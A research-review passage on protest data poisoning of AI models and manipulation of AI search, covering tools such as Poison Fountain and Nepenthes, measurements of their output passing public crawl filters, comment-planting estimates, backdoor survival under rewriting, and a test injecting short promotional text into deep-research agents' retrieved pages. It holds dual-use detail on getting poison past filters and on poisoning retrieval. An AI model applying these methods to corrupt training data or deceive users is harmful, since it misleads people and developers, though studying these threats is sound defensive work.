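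Reinforcement learning with tests is the most promising way to correct poisoned code models. The developer runs programs written by the model and trains it to write more like the ones that pass. If a model has learned to misuse a function, its programs will fail any test that depends on using that function correctly, so training should gradually remove the error. However, this training can't correct problems that the tests don't check for, and a program with a security weakness or a slow method may pass them all. Factual errors are harder to correct because software can't check most statements about the world by running them as it does programs.

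This argument is still based only on how the method works. Xiao and colleagues say they didn't test reinforcement learning or pretraining from scratch, and no published study appears to have measured how much of a code poison survives reinforcement learning. Protesters would probably have the most success with falsehoods about little-discussed subjects, where neither tests nor a large amount of correct text would expose the error.

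## Measurements of what deployed tools put into training data

In the experiments on text and code models, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A protester's poison gets there only if a crawler fetches the page, someone stores it, and it passes the filters. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues traced the output of three text and code tools along this route. Some of it had reached Common Crawl, and public filters kept some kinds of it as readily as genuine material, but the amounts were tiny compared with the size of the web.

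### How many protesters poison text and code

The study began with 931,640 posts written in 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four support it, two host debates between the two sides and four discuss AI in general. A keyword search for 46 known tools and actions picked out 23,913 posts. A language model then selected the 3,312 that described a concrete action against AI, such as announcing a tool, recommending one or asking how to use it. Its choices agreed closely with those of human coders.

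Data poisoning accounted for 151 of these posts, or 4.6%. The study counts Nightshade as image cloaking because it alters pictures, and Nightshade was the most mentioned tool (465 times, against 64 for Poison Fountain). Poisoning in the wider sense, including Nightshade, is therefore more common than 4.6%. Poisoning of text and code is rare even among people who campaign against AI, and 59 of the 151 posts came from Poison Fountain's own forum. Its true share is probably lower still, because the keyword search missed most actions that involve no named tool, such as opting out.

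Zhang and colleagues examined 465 Reddit threads about nine tools, including the comments, because a post about a tool doesn't show that anyone installed it. They found 57 threads in which someone claimed to have deployed a tool, and about 12 of those concerned Poison Fountain. There could be many more deployments, since site owners may run such tools without mentioning it on Reddit.

Press accounts, including Futurism's, describe Poison Fountain as the work of a group of insiders at AI companies. On Reddit, it looks more like the work of one person. One developer wrote most of the forum's posts and 22.9% of its 3,182 comments, and supplied ready-made settings for common web servers. Claims that the poison works appear in 39.5% of the threads, and doubts appear in 16.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a handful of maintainers keep this kind of poisoning going and that most other people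 in the forum only talk about it. If the feed went offline, the sites that forward crawlers to it would have nothing to pass on.

### What the tools produce

In August 2026, the researchers collected 2,000 responses from the Poison Fountain feed. About half were code in various programming languages. Most of the rest read like technical documentation, and some read like news reports. Three researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand. They called a document defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic.

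By that standard, 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text was defective. The most common fault was broken logic in the text and misuse of real functions in the code. One program stored an empty value whenever it had real data and tried to store the data when there was none. A baseball report had the Kansas City Royals playing the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. Another document described a feature as requiring Python 3.20, which has not been released.

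The checkers found nothing wrong with roughly a third of the documents. The errors in the published examples are small changes to otherwise sound material, so the share of wrong words is much lower than the share of defective documents. A model trained on Poison Fountain's output therefore also learns a good deal of correct code.

None of the confirmed errors appeared twice in the 2,000 documents, so they probably act more like scattered noise than one coordinated falsehood. But the same kinds of mistake do recur, and a model might learn those. The lack of repeated errors also makes the poison hard to trace, because a web search for an invented team or function will find, at most, the page it came from.

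Nepenthes generates text with a Markov chain, which chooses each word based on the few words before it. The sentences make no sense, though the phrases within them sound natural. According to the project's website, as quoted by OSnews, this text is optional and is offered in the hope of speeding up "model collapse", the decline of models that train on machine-made text.

Iocaine's pages contain titles, strings of words and links, but no article. According to its documentation, the tool is mainly meant to reduce the load that crawlers put on a website. Its author noticed that crawlers kept a steadier pace and disguised themselves less when they received plausible-looking pages. The documentation still ends with a call for everyone to poison AI, so that companies "won't have anything to crawl".

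### What a public archive stored

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl because it publishes both an index and the stored pages, so they could check what its crawler had received. They gathered 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit and narrowed them to eight that people had publicly described as serving generated content. The six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained tool output from three of the eight.

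| Source | Pages stored | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The tools' developers run all three sites. The researchers found nothing from the one independent site on their list that relayed Poison Fountain. Other sites were missing for ordinary reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another returned only a "too many requests" error.

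To see what 564 documents amount to, one can compare them with the size of the crawls. Common Crawl reported between 1.97 billion and 2.3 billion pages for each of the six months, or 12.82 billion altogether:

564 ÷ 12,820,000,000 ≈ 0.0000044%

That is about 44 pages per billion. Poison Fountain's 14 documents are about one per billion. Two more sites, run by Iocaine's developer, held another 4,353 distinct documents, which the main count excludes because no Reddit post had disclosed them. Including them raises the total from about 44 to about 380 per billion.

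The 564 documents outnumber the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments, but they share no trigger and are mostly gibberish, so any harm they do depends on their share of the data. If 1% poison raised perplexity by 10%, and the damage scaled with the square root of the poison's share (an exponent of 0.5, the most pessimistic case in the theory), the 564 documents would raise perplexity by about 0.02%. With an exponent of 1, the rise would be about 0.00004%. Protesters would have needed 128 million pages to make up 1% of the six crawls.

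Common Crawl's archive may have missed some poisoned pages because its crawler follows robots.txt, which the forum add-on by elmuerte uses to tell crawlers to stay away. Any copies of those pages would be in company collections that outsiders cannot inspect.

### What commercial crawlers fetch

*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) provides limited evidence about commercial crawling. It describes an experiment with a fictitious company's website that could generate tens of billions of pages. The aim was to see what would happen if a site offered practically unlimited text and didn't slow or block any crawler; Silvers wasn't protesting. Silvers presented the results at a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

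In five months the site answered a billion requests for 969 million different pages. Silvers attributes 248 million of the requests to the crawler for Alibaba's Qwen models, 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot, 97 million to Tencent and 63 million to Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Google's crawlers made fewer than six million. Traffic peaked at about 1,500 requests a second.

One percent of the six Common Crawl collections would be 128 million pages, and this single site served more than seven times that many. Commercial crawlers may therefore gather far more generated text than Common Crawl does. Part of the difference probably comes from speed, since Silvers's site replied in about ten milliseconds, while Nepenthes deliberately responds slowly to waste a crawler's time. A slower tarpit delivers fewer pages, so wasting a crawler's time works against filling a training set with nonsense.

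Silvers's server could count requests but couldn't show whether the companies trained on the pages. All of the pages came from one domain, so a company could discard them all at once. The site also assembled the pages from lists of prepared text, so a filter for near-duplicates would probably have removed many of them.

### What the filters keep

To find out what happens after a page is stored, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the filters used to create three public text collections (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline). They ran each tool's output through these filters, along with ordinary pages from Common Crawl and genuine technical documentation. The table shows the share of documents that passed.

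| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Few ordinary pages passed the filters, mainly because the filters keep only English and just 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English. Of the ordinary pages that passed the language check, FineWeb's filters kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. Poison Fountain's text was therefore much less likely than a typical English page to pass FineWeb's filters, and about as likely to pass C4's.

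FineWeb's filters weren't detecting the errors, though. They discarded genuine technical documentation even more often than Poison Fountain's imitations of it. Of the 158 text documents checked by hand, the filters kept 27, and 23 of those were defective. The sample is too small to show that the filters favoured defective documents, but there is no sign that they selectively removed them.

Page format mattered more than correctness in getting past filters. The blogger's home-made tarpit serves nonsense, yet 38 of its 55 archived documents passed FineWeb's filters. Zhang and colleagues put their own nonsense into the same page format, then changed one formatting detail at a time. One of these changes cut the share of pages that passed FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%, even though the wording stayed the same.

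Some pipelines also use a classifier trained to recognise good pages. These classifiers can score Poison Fountain's text highly, because documentation looks educational whether or not it is accurate. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated the text slightly above FineWeb's real pages for educational value. When run alone, DCLM-baseline's classifier accepted 42.6% of it, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages.

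Code filters were even less effective. The filters behind StarCoder2, an open programming model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the hosting service GitHub and 95.3% of code from a public training collection. Of the hand-checked Poison Fountain programs that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. Nearly all of Poison Fountain's code was grammatically valid, and it referred to missing software components less often than real code did.

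The 93.6% figure assumes that the poisoned code gets into public code repositories, where StarCoder2's training data comes from. Poison Fountain serves its code through web pages, so someone would have to upload it to a repository. At least one tool does this automatically, but the study provides no evidence of how much poisoned code GitHub holds.

Developers could ask a language model to check whether documents are correct. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on the 322 hand-checked documents. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the best model's agreement with the human verdict was 0.57, while the human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92. Three models came close to the right overall rate of defects but flagged the wrong documents. The models were especially likely to miss broken logic, which a reader can often spot only by following the whole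 document. The six models weren't the strongest available in late 2026, and a better one might do well, but running it over billions of pages would be expensive.

Checking where a page came from may take less work. Blocking three sites would have kept all 564 documents out, and people had disclosed all three on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers monitor such disclosures. This approach would work less well against Poison Fountain, which is supposed to spread through participating sites that serve the poison from their own addresses, alongside their real pages.

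Filtering may not reduce the share of poison much. At the measured rates, about 53 of the archived documents from the two tarpits would pass FineWeb's filters, 15 from the Nepenthes maze and 38 from the blogger's site. About 8.7% of ordinary pages, or roughly 1.1 billion from the six crawls, would also pass. The filtered data would then contain about 48 poisoned documents per billion, compared with 44 before filtering.

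These figures come from public pipelines. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish theirs, which may check sources and content more thoroughly. One poisoned page is known to have got into a finished public collection, FineWeb. Its released version covers crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, but four of those crawls had stored 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze. Zhang and colleagues searched two of the four, which held 36 of the pages, and found one of them among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. It contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", but FineWeb's language filter was 98.5% confident that it was English.

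One page also matches the filter test, since 3% of 36 is about one. The rebuilt filters therefore seem to approximate the real ones fairly well, at least for Nepenthes.

### Comments on other people's pages

Most protest tools need a website of one's own, and a developer can block a website. Comments are harder to block because they sit on ordinary pages beside text that a developer wants. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's page would end up in training data. They were concerned with propaganda, but protesters could also post comments. Their estimate multiplies three shares:

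inclusion rate = pages with comments × comments that survive text extraction × pages that pass the filters

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. To measure how much planted text would survive processing, they replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with their own, averaging about 37 words, and ran a program that extracts readable text from a page's code. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, the training data for the open model OLMo 3. Rules about form kept 28.8% of the remaining pages, a language check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three.

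Someone who tried to comment on random pages would therefore get a comment into the training data about once in 740 attempts. Reaching 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which an organised campaign with automated accounts could manage.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison assumes a planted comment on every page that has a comment section. In a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, that would mean about 73 million comments, of which about 2.9 million would get into the training data. Zhang and colleagues found far fewer, 564 documents in six crawls. The comparison also counts whole pages, although the planted comment is only a small part of each one.

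The estimate is probably too high even for a determined group. The researchers detected comment sections but didn't test whether the sites would accept a comment, since posting could have harmed the sites' users. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the inclusion rate to about 0.03%, and spam filters and moderators would lower it further.

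The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a bad comment can get through on a good page. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the same kind of page with its original comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. They also had a language model reword the planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, but this didn't significantly improve the pass rate.

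Advertisements did not provide a way into training data, although, like comments, they let outsiders place text on other people's pages. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's data, because sites load advertisements separately after the page itself.

### What rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues tested the rewriting step that some developers add. They inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

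| Planted text | What survived | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and characters | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | Repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Answer | 70.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than a rival | Claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting would therefore disable most backdoors, which don't work without their triggers. Poison Fountain's invented facts would probably survive as often as the claims about companies did, except where the rewriting model had the correct information and fixed them. No published test appears to have covered these invented facts or Nepenthes's nonsense. A rewriting model might discard the nonsense or make it more believable. The test didn't include code either.

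### What reaches the model after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues trained models on text favouring one company over a rival, and the results show how the surviving claims affect a model. The table compares the smallest and largest models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on clean example conversations. Each score is how often the model preferred the promoted company in new statements, so a model with no preference would score 50%.

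| Parameters | Stage | Clean data | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | Before tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million | After tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion | Before tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion | After tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, the higher poison rate produced a bias of about 19 points in both models. The lower rate produced a bias of 3 points in the small model and 11 in the large one, which had trained on more poisoned text. The total amount of poison may therefore matter for biased claims as well as for backdoors, until the bias reaches a ceiling. If so, a fixed share of poison would not become harmless as training sets grow.

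After tuning, the large model's bias was only 2 to 3 points, which could be chance with 20 test statements for each pair of companies. The figures in the table come from poison labelled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Without those labels, the text looked more like a real comment, and the largest model's bias at 0.1% poison fell from about 18 points before tuning to nothing measurable afterwards.

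Real comments are unlikely to reach even the lower of these rates. If the average page has 750 words, a 37-word comment makes up about 5% of it. With comments on 0.13% of the pages in the training data, the poison rate would be about 0.007%, but only if all 2.9 million comments promoted the same claim.

The task would be easier in languages with little text online, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the data. Graf and colleagues therefore consider groups that train non-English models especially exposed. They also warn that developers who publish their data sources and filters, as the makers of OLMo do, make it easier to tailor poison to them.

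## Case reports: false answers in live products and harm to bystanders

As far as outsiders can measure, protesters have put very little false text into training data. They have had more success with live answers. In 2026, a Reddit group and a novelist each got an invented story into a search engine's AI summaries. In both cases, the system picked up the story from web pages while answering.

Some clues help distinguish a false answer caused by retrieval from one caused by training. An answer built by retrieval usually links to its source and can appear within a day of someone posting the page. A falsehood learned in training would appear even with web search turned off, and in every product built on the same model. It could not appear until the developer released a model trained on data collected after the falsehood went online.

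### The rabies story on DuckDuckGo

The Reddit group r/poisonai started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews. Its members post absurd claims and reply to each other as if the claims were true. One post claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance bit him. It gave Vance's age as 205 and cited an article that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had supposedly written in crayon on a restaurant colouring sheet.

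The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo's answer cited a false article on a site named WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. The answer didn't link to Reddit. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) explains that WKNA49 is a fake news site, apparently run largely by AI, which had based a story on the group's posts. The joke therefore appeared to have a second source that looked like local news.

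DuckDuckGo's help pages say that this feature, Search Assist, scans the web for relevant pages, writes a short answer from them and links to one or two. That makes retrieval the obvious source of the false answer, but some accounts blamed training. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the answer to a hallucination influenced by poisoned training. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, fixed the result and promised further updates. The fix suggests that training was not the cause, because removing a story learned in training would have required a different model.

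The false answer was probably live for no more than two and a half weeks before the press noticed, since the story gave 7 June as the date of death and Jezebel covered it on 25 June. It is unknown how many people saw it. One screenshot shows the search "when did trump die of rabies", which already assumes the story is true. AdNews reports that people who asked whether the president was dead also got the false answer. That would be a more serious failure, because an ordinary user might well ask that question.

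The group had less success with other AI models. Some members complain, in character, that these models label the claim that Vance died as satirical misinformation. Reddit has not acted against the group because it considers the posts clearly satire, so members can keep posting.

### The cat that spoke Cantonese

In December 2025 the novelist Chuck Wendig noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he had a cat named Boomba, though he has no cat. Further searches returned claims that Boomba had died and that Wendig had adopted another cat, Franken. Google cited Wendig's blog for this, but PC Gamer's *Google's AI overview search results are so dumb* reported that neither name appeared there. The summaries also claimed that he had cancer. These answers appeared before any poisoning had taken place.

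Wendig wrote a mocking post about these errors and ended it with a cat he had invented, Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wore a small top hat and spoke limited Cantonese. Six weeks later, AI Overviews presented the cat as real and cited the blog.

The correction didn't hold. In *Vital Cat Update* (2026), a post on his blog Terribleminds, Wendig complained that by 19 February 2026 Google's summary described the cat as a joke. He thought that PC Gamer's article had probably caused the change. In the post, he insisted that the cat was real and added an owl and an emu. The next day, a reader searched for whether Wendig was allergic to cats and copied the result into a comment. According to the result, he was allergic but lived with Sir Mewlington anyway, and the source given was a February 2026 blog post. This is only one reader's report, but training can't explain an answer that draws on a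 day-old post.

This kind of falsehood is difficult to filter out because an author's own blog is normally the best source on the author's pets, and hardly anyone else writes about them. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that people can steer an AI system's answers about a subject without publishing much about it.

### Sellers, fraudsters and governments

Sellers exploit the same weakness. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community interested in supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies had been covertly posting there to influence chatbots' answers (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

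404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an example from a Reddit moderator. Someone posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about cholesterol. After the thread drew comments, the poster added a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. Other companies openly sell Reddit placements as a way to change AI search results.

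In the incident with the clearest victims, the FBI alleges that an Oregon man used Google AI Overviews to pass himself off as a professional American football player (Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

Governments have tried it too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that imitated an American think tank's site and published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built it, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The column warns that such text ends up in training data, where its source is lost, but this is a prediction that doesn't account for the filters that discard most of what developers crawl.

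### What thirteen words in a Reddit thread can do

These reports can't show how often such attempts work, because failed attempts rarely make the news. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured the success rate in a simulation at Cornell Tech. They studied deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a report from the results.

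The researchers asked three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same few pages kept coming up however someone phrased the question. In one topic, a single YouTube video appeared in the results for 11 questions.

A manipulator therefore doesn't need to guess what people will ask. The researchers took the user-written page that came up most often for each topic and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract that the search engine returned. One addition recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the resulting report called it "highly recommended". The researchers altered the results before the agent received them, so they put nothing false on the live web.

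| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invented product, when the page came up | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the other two multiplied together. Agents that read a full Reddit thread with about 130 words added at the end were harder to fool. The added words made up less than 4% of what these agents read, but 18% to 31% of their reports still named the product.

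Results varied widely by subject. When the altered page came up, two of the systems named an invented roadside-assistance service in at least two-thirds of their reports, but none named an invented cryptocurrency in more than 30%. After moderators reported real manipulation, the researchers tested 460 questions about supplements, adapted from Reddit posts. In 46 of its reports (10%), the agent recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

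The researchers obtained these figures under conditions that made the system vulnerable. They chose topics where Reddit advice is common, used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to write the reports, and assumed that no moderator would delete the addition.

Filters for clumsy writing failed because the planted text was more fluent than real comments. Blocking eight sites with user-written content stopped the manipulation and lowered an automatic quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov think the true loss is larger, since the score mostly reflects how well the model writes rather than what it has learned from people's experience. A developer could still reasonably block these sites for medical questions and allow them for restaurant questions.

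Commercial systems differ in how often they cite user-written sites. These sites accounted for 623 of the 5,157 citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 in reports by OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's system may have read more of these pages than it cited.

### How much of the problem is protest

Protest probably accounts for a small share of deliberate manipulation, though press reports can't be used to estimate a percentage because they favour funny and alarming cases. Protesters' successes are more likely to become public than sellers' are, because protesters want people to notice the false answer and they celebrate when a search engine repeats a joke as fact. Sellers want people to believe the false answer, so they have good reason to hide how it got there.

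Sellers also have far more money than protesters. Traditional search engine optimisation, or getting pages to rank highly, is worth more than $80 billion a year according to a figure the Cornell researchers cite, and part of that industry is now turning to AI answers. By contrast, few people on Reddit claim to have deployed a protest tool.

Ford sees little practical difference between a poisoning group and a company trying to improve how AI systems describe its brand. The main difference so far has been where they post. A developer can exclude r/poisonai with one rule because almost everything in it is false, whereas the manipulators of r/biohackers hide among people asking real questions. Protesters could copy them, but they would also mislead the people who read those threads.

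Many false answers involve no manipulation. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old Reddit joke that could not have been meant for an AI system.

### Why there is no confirmed case from training

None of these incidents confirms that protest poison in training data has made a production model worse. The closest documented case is a single page of Nepenthes nonsense that researchers found in FineWeb. It shows that a tarpit's output can get into a finished training set, but not that it made any model worse.

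To confirm that protest poisoning caused a false answer in a live product, someone would have to show that the error persists without web search and trace it to protest pages in the training data. Ideally, they would also compare the model with one trained without those pages. For a closed commercial model, only the developer could do all this, and it would have little reason to publish the result.

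The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence against small errors. A model that learned a wrong date for a minor battle would look the same as one that made the date up, as Google's system made up Boomba. Journalists also find retrieval cases more easily than training cases, because the answer links to its source. Poison Fountain is only about a year old, so developers may have finished collecting data for some current models before its output spread.

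The lack of reports is better evidence against widespread damage. If a popular chatbot had become clearly worse at ordinary questions, users would complain and outside testers would see its scores fall, even if the developer disclosed nothing. The tiny amounts of poison in Common Crawl's archive also give no reason to expect such a decline.

### Who gets hurt besides the companies

So far, the documented harm to users from protest poisoning is mostly confusion. The AI Incident Database lists Trump, Vance and the general public among those allegedly harmed by the rabies answer, but its entry mentions nobody who acted on it. The women in the alleged fraud lost money to criminals, and the members of r/biohackers lost a subject of discussion because of advertisers.

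More serious harm is easy to predict, partly because many people don't check sources. *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, from AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw Google's AI summaries were about half as likely to click on a search result, and a quarter ended their browsing session there. Someone who doesn't click never sees the page that would reveal the joke, which matters much more when the answer gives a drug dose than when it describes an imaginary cat.

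Blind readers face a more direct problem, because protective fonts give their screen readers the same altered text they give crawlers. With Sans AI, a blind visitor would hear reversed words or meaningless symbols and know that something was wrong. ShieldFont could be worse, because its decoy text is fluent and often changes the facts, so a blind reader could be misinformed without knowing it. Anyone who copies the text or runs it through a translation tool would have the same problem.

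A site can avoid this by offering a plain version, but a crawler could read that version too. Without one, people who rely on screen readers will almost certainly lose access, while a company could still recover the words from a screenshot.

Harm to small and academic developers is still a prediction. A large company can license text or pay people to investigate suspicious sites, whereas a university group often trains on a public collection without changing it. But the publisher of a collection can clean it once for everyone, and so far there is little protest material to remove. Groups that work in languages with little online text have more reason to worry.

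Poison can also hit the crawlers that behave best, since Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and still stored pages from Poison Fountain's feed.

The effects on image classifiers, such as software that identifies plants or describes photographs to blind people, are the least understood. Nightshade targets image generators and leaves its captions truthful, so a classifier built differently might learn normally from its pictures. Fawkes showed that altered pictures can harm a classifier, at least until newer systems resisted it. Any damage would probably depend on which feature extractor the classifier uses.

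### The protesters' reply

Protesters answer that companies created the problem by taking work without permission. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026), a Polish essay, summarises the case for poisoning as civil disobedience in the tradition of strikes, boycotts and Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. On this view, AI companies are committing theft on an industrial scale, and poisoning is one of the few ways an individual can resist. A site owner who serves nonsense to a crawler that ignored robots.txt can add that the company could have avoided the nonsense by respecting the request.

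The reply is also strong when a developer chooses to build answers from unchecked pages. Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, told 404 Media that AI systems in effect rely on the volunteers who moderate Reddit and edit Wikipedia to decide what is trustworthy. Zhang, a co-author, thought that fixing embarrassing answers was more the AI companies' job than the websites'.

But the person who receives a false answer usually had no part in the scraping, and neither did the blind visitor to a scrambled page. The consent argument supports owners altering their own pages much better than it supports posting false stories on Reddit, where nobody is protecting their own work. Protesters can reduce the harm by choosing obviously absurd falsehoods, as r/poisonai mostly does, although DuckDuckGo's summary removed much of the absurdity that marked the story as a joke.

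Wilkowski doubts that poisoning is effective resistance, because it protects only people who know about the tools and because companies eventually repair the weaknesses it exposes. Wilkowski argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some of its most critical applications. Wrong answers in those applications would also hurt bystanders most.

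## Surveys and disclosures: how many owners take part and how developers source data

People can keep poisoning data for years even if it does little damage, as long as they still feel wronged and the tools take little money or effort to use. Surveys suggest that many visual artists are in that position. Website owners have mostly blocked crawlers instead, and AI companies disclose too little for either group to tell whether its efforts have worked.

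### What artists say and what they do

Before Glaze came out, Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them full-time or part-time artists. More than 89% had already acted against AI imitation or planned to. Over 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to remove some of it or post less. Just over half of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers. Cloaking appeals to people in that position because they can keep their pictures online.

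In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 artists who share work online. Of the 169 who had taken some kind of action, 71% (about 120) had used Glaze. The share among artists in general is probably lower, because the team included two of Glaze's makers, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, and recruited through artists' professional networks, as the Glaze survey had. People in those networks are more likely than other artists to know the tool.

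Artists' opposition to AI has not faded since. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026. About 99% disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work. The researchers warn that a survey about AI's effects on the workplace may attract people with strong negative views. They also call the use of tools such as Glaze and Nightshade "understudied", so this survey doesn't show how many artists still cloak their pictures.

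Liu and colleagues' study also shows that intentions can differ greatly from behaviour. More than 97% of the surveyed artists said they would like a way to block AI crawlers, and most said they were "very likely" to use one. The researchers also checked 1,182 artists' websites. About a fifth used Squarespace, a hosting service with a simple setting that tells AI crawlers to stay away, but only 17% of those sites had it switched on. Many of the owners may not have known about the setting, since 59% of the surveyed artists had never heard of robots.txt. Still, the 92% of artists in the Glaze survey who were willing to post cloaked pictures are a weak guide to how many do, because they were judging sample pictures and didn't have to run the software.

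Artists may use a tool even if they doubt it works. Most of the artists who learned about robots.txt from Liu and colleagues' survey didn't trust AI companies to respect it, but 47% of all respondents had adopted it or were interested in doing so. Over 80% of the artists in the Glaze survey had already used watermarks or low-resolution copies, which offer limited protection. Artists may well keep using Glaze even though researchers have published methods for removing it. Zakuga, the illustrator who runs every piece through both Chicago tools, told Scientific American that the visible changes were a "necessary sacrifice" and that she would keep using the tools for as long as she could.

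### Why nine million downloads are not nine million users

By June 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. Longreads' *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reports more than two million Nightshade downloads as of that March, so most of the downloads were of Glaze, which isn't meant to damage models.

The Glaze paper estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of independent artists worldwide. Nine million downloads is many times that number, so the count probably includes hobbyists, curious people, researchers and many repeat downloads. Shan and colleagues still release updates, such as version 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards. An artist who installs every update may be counted several times.

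A download also doesn't show that anyone protected a picture. The number of protected pictures online would be more useful, but nobody appears to have published a count. If 100,000 artists each posted 100 protected pictures a year, they would add ten million pictures annually, or 0.2% of a collection of five billion, the size of the LAION set that the Glaze paper describes. If most of those pictures carried only Glaze, and the rest carried Nightshade but covered many different subjects, few words would have enough poisoned pictures to change what a general image model produces for them.

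How long cloaking takes depends on the artist's computer. In the 2023 tests, Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. VentureBeat's *Glaze 2* reports that the second version cut the time from four minutes to two on some cards and from 50 seconds to 30 on others. Zakuga's estimate is much higher, at hours for a single image, perhaps because she runs two tools. At 7.3 minutes each, cloaking an old portfolio of 500 pictures would take about 60 hours, although the computer can run overnight. The effect on the picture may put off more people than the wait. The University of Chicago team says the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so they show more in a cartoon than in a heavily textured painting.

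All of these figures concern visual artists. There appears to be no comparable survey of writers or of people who run tarpits. The best evidence on those groups is still the Reddit study, in which few people said they had deployed a tool.

### How far blocking has spread

Far more website owners block crawlers than feed them poisoned data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains used in three public training sets, including C4, and measured how much of the text came from sites whose robots.txt file fully blocked at least one crawler run by an AI company or a web archive.

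| Source of the text | Share restricted in 2023 | Share restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites in the training sets | about 1% | 5–7% |
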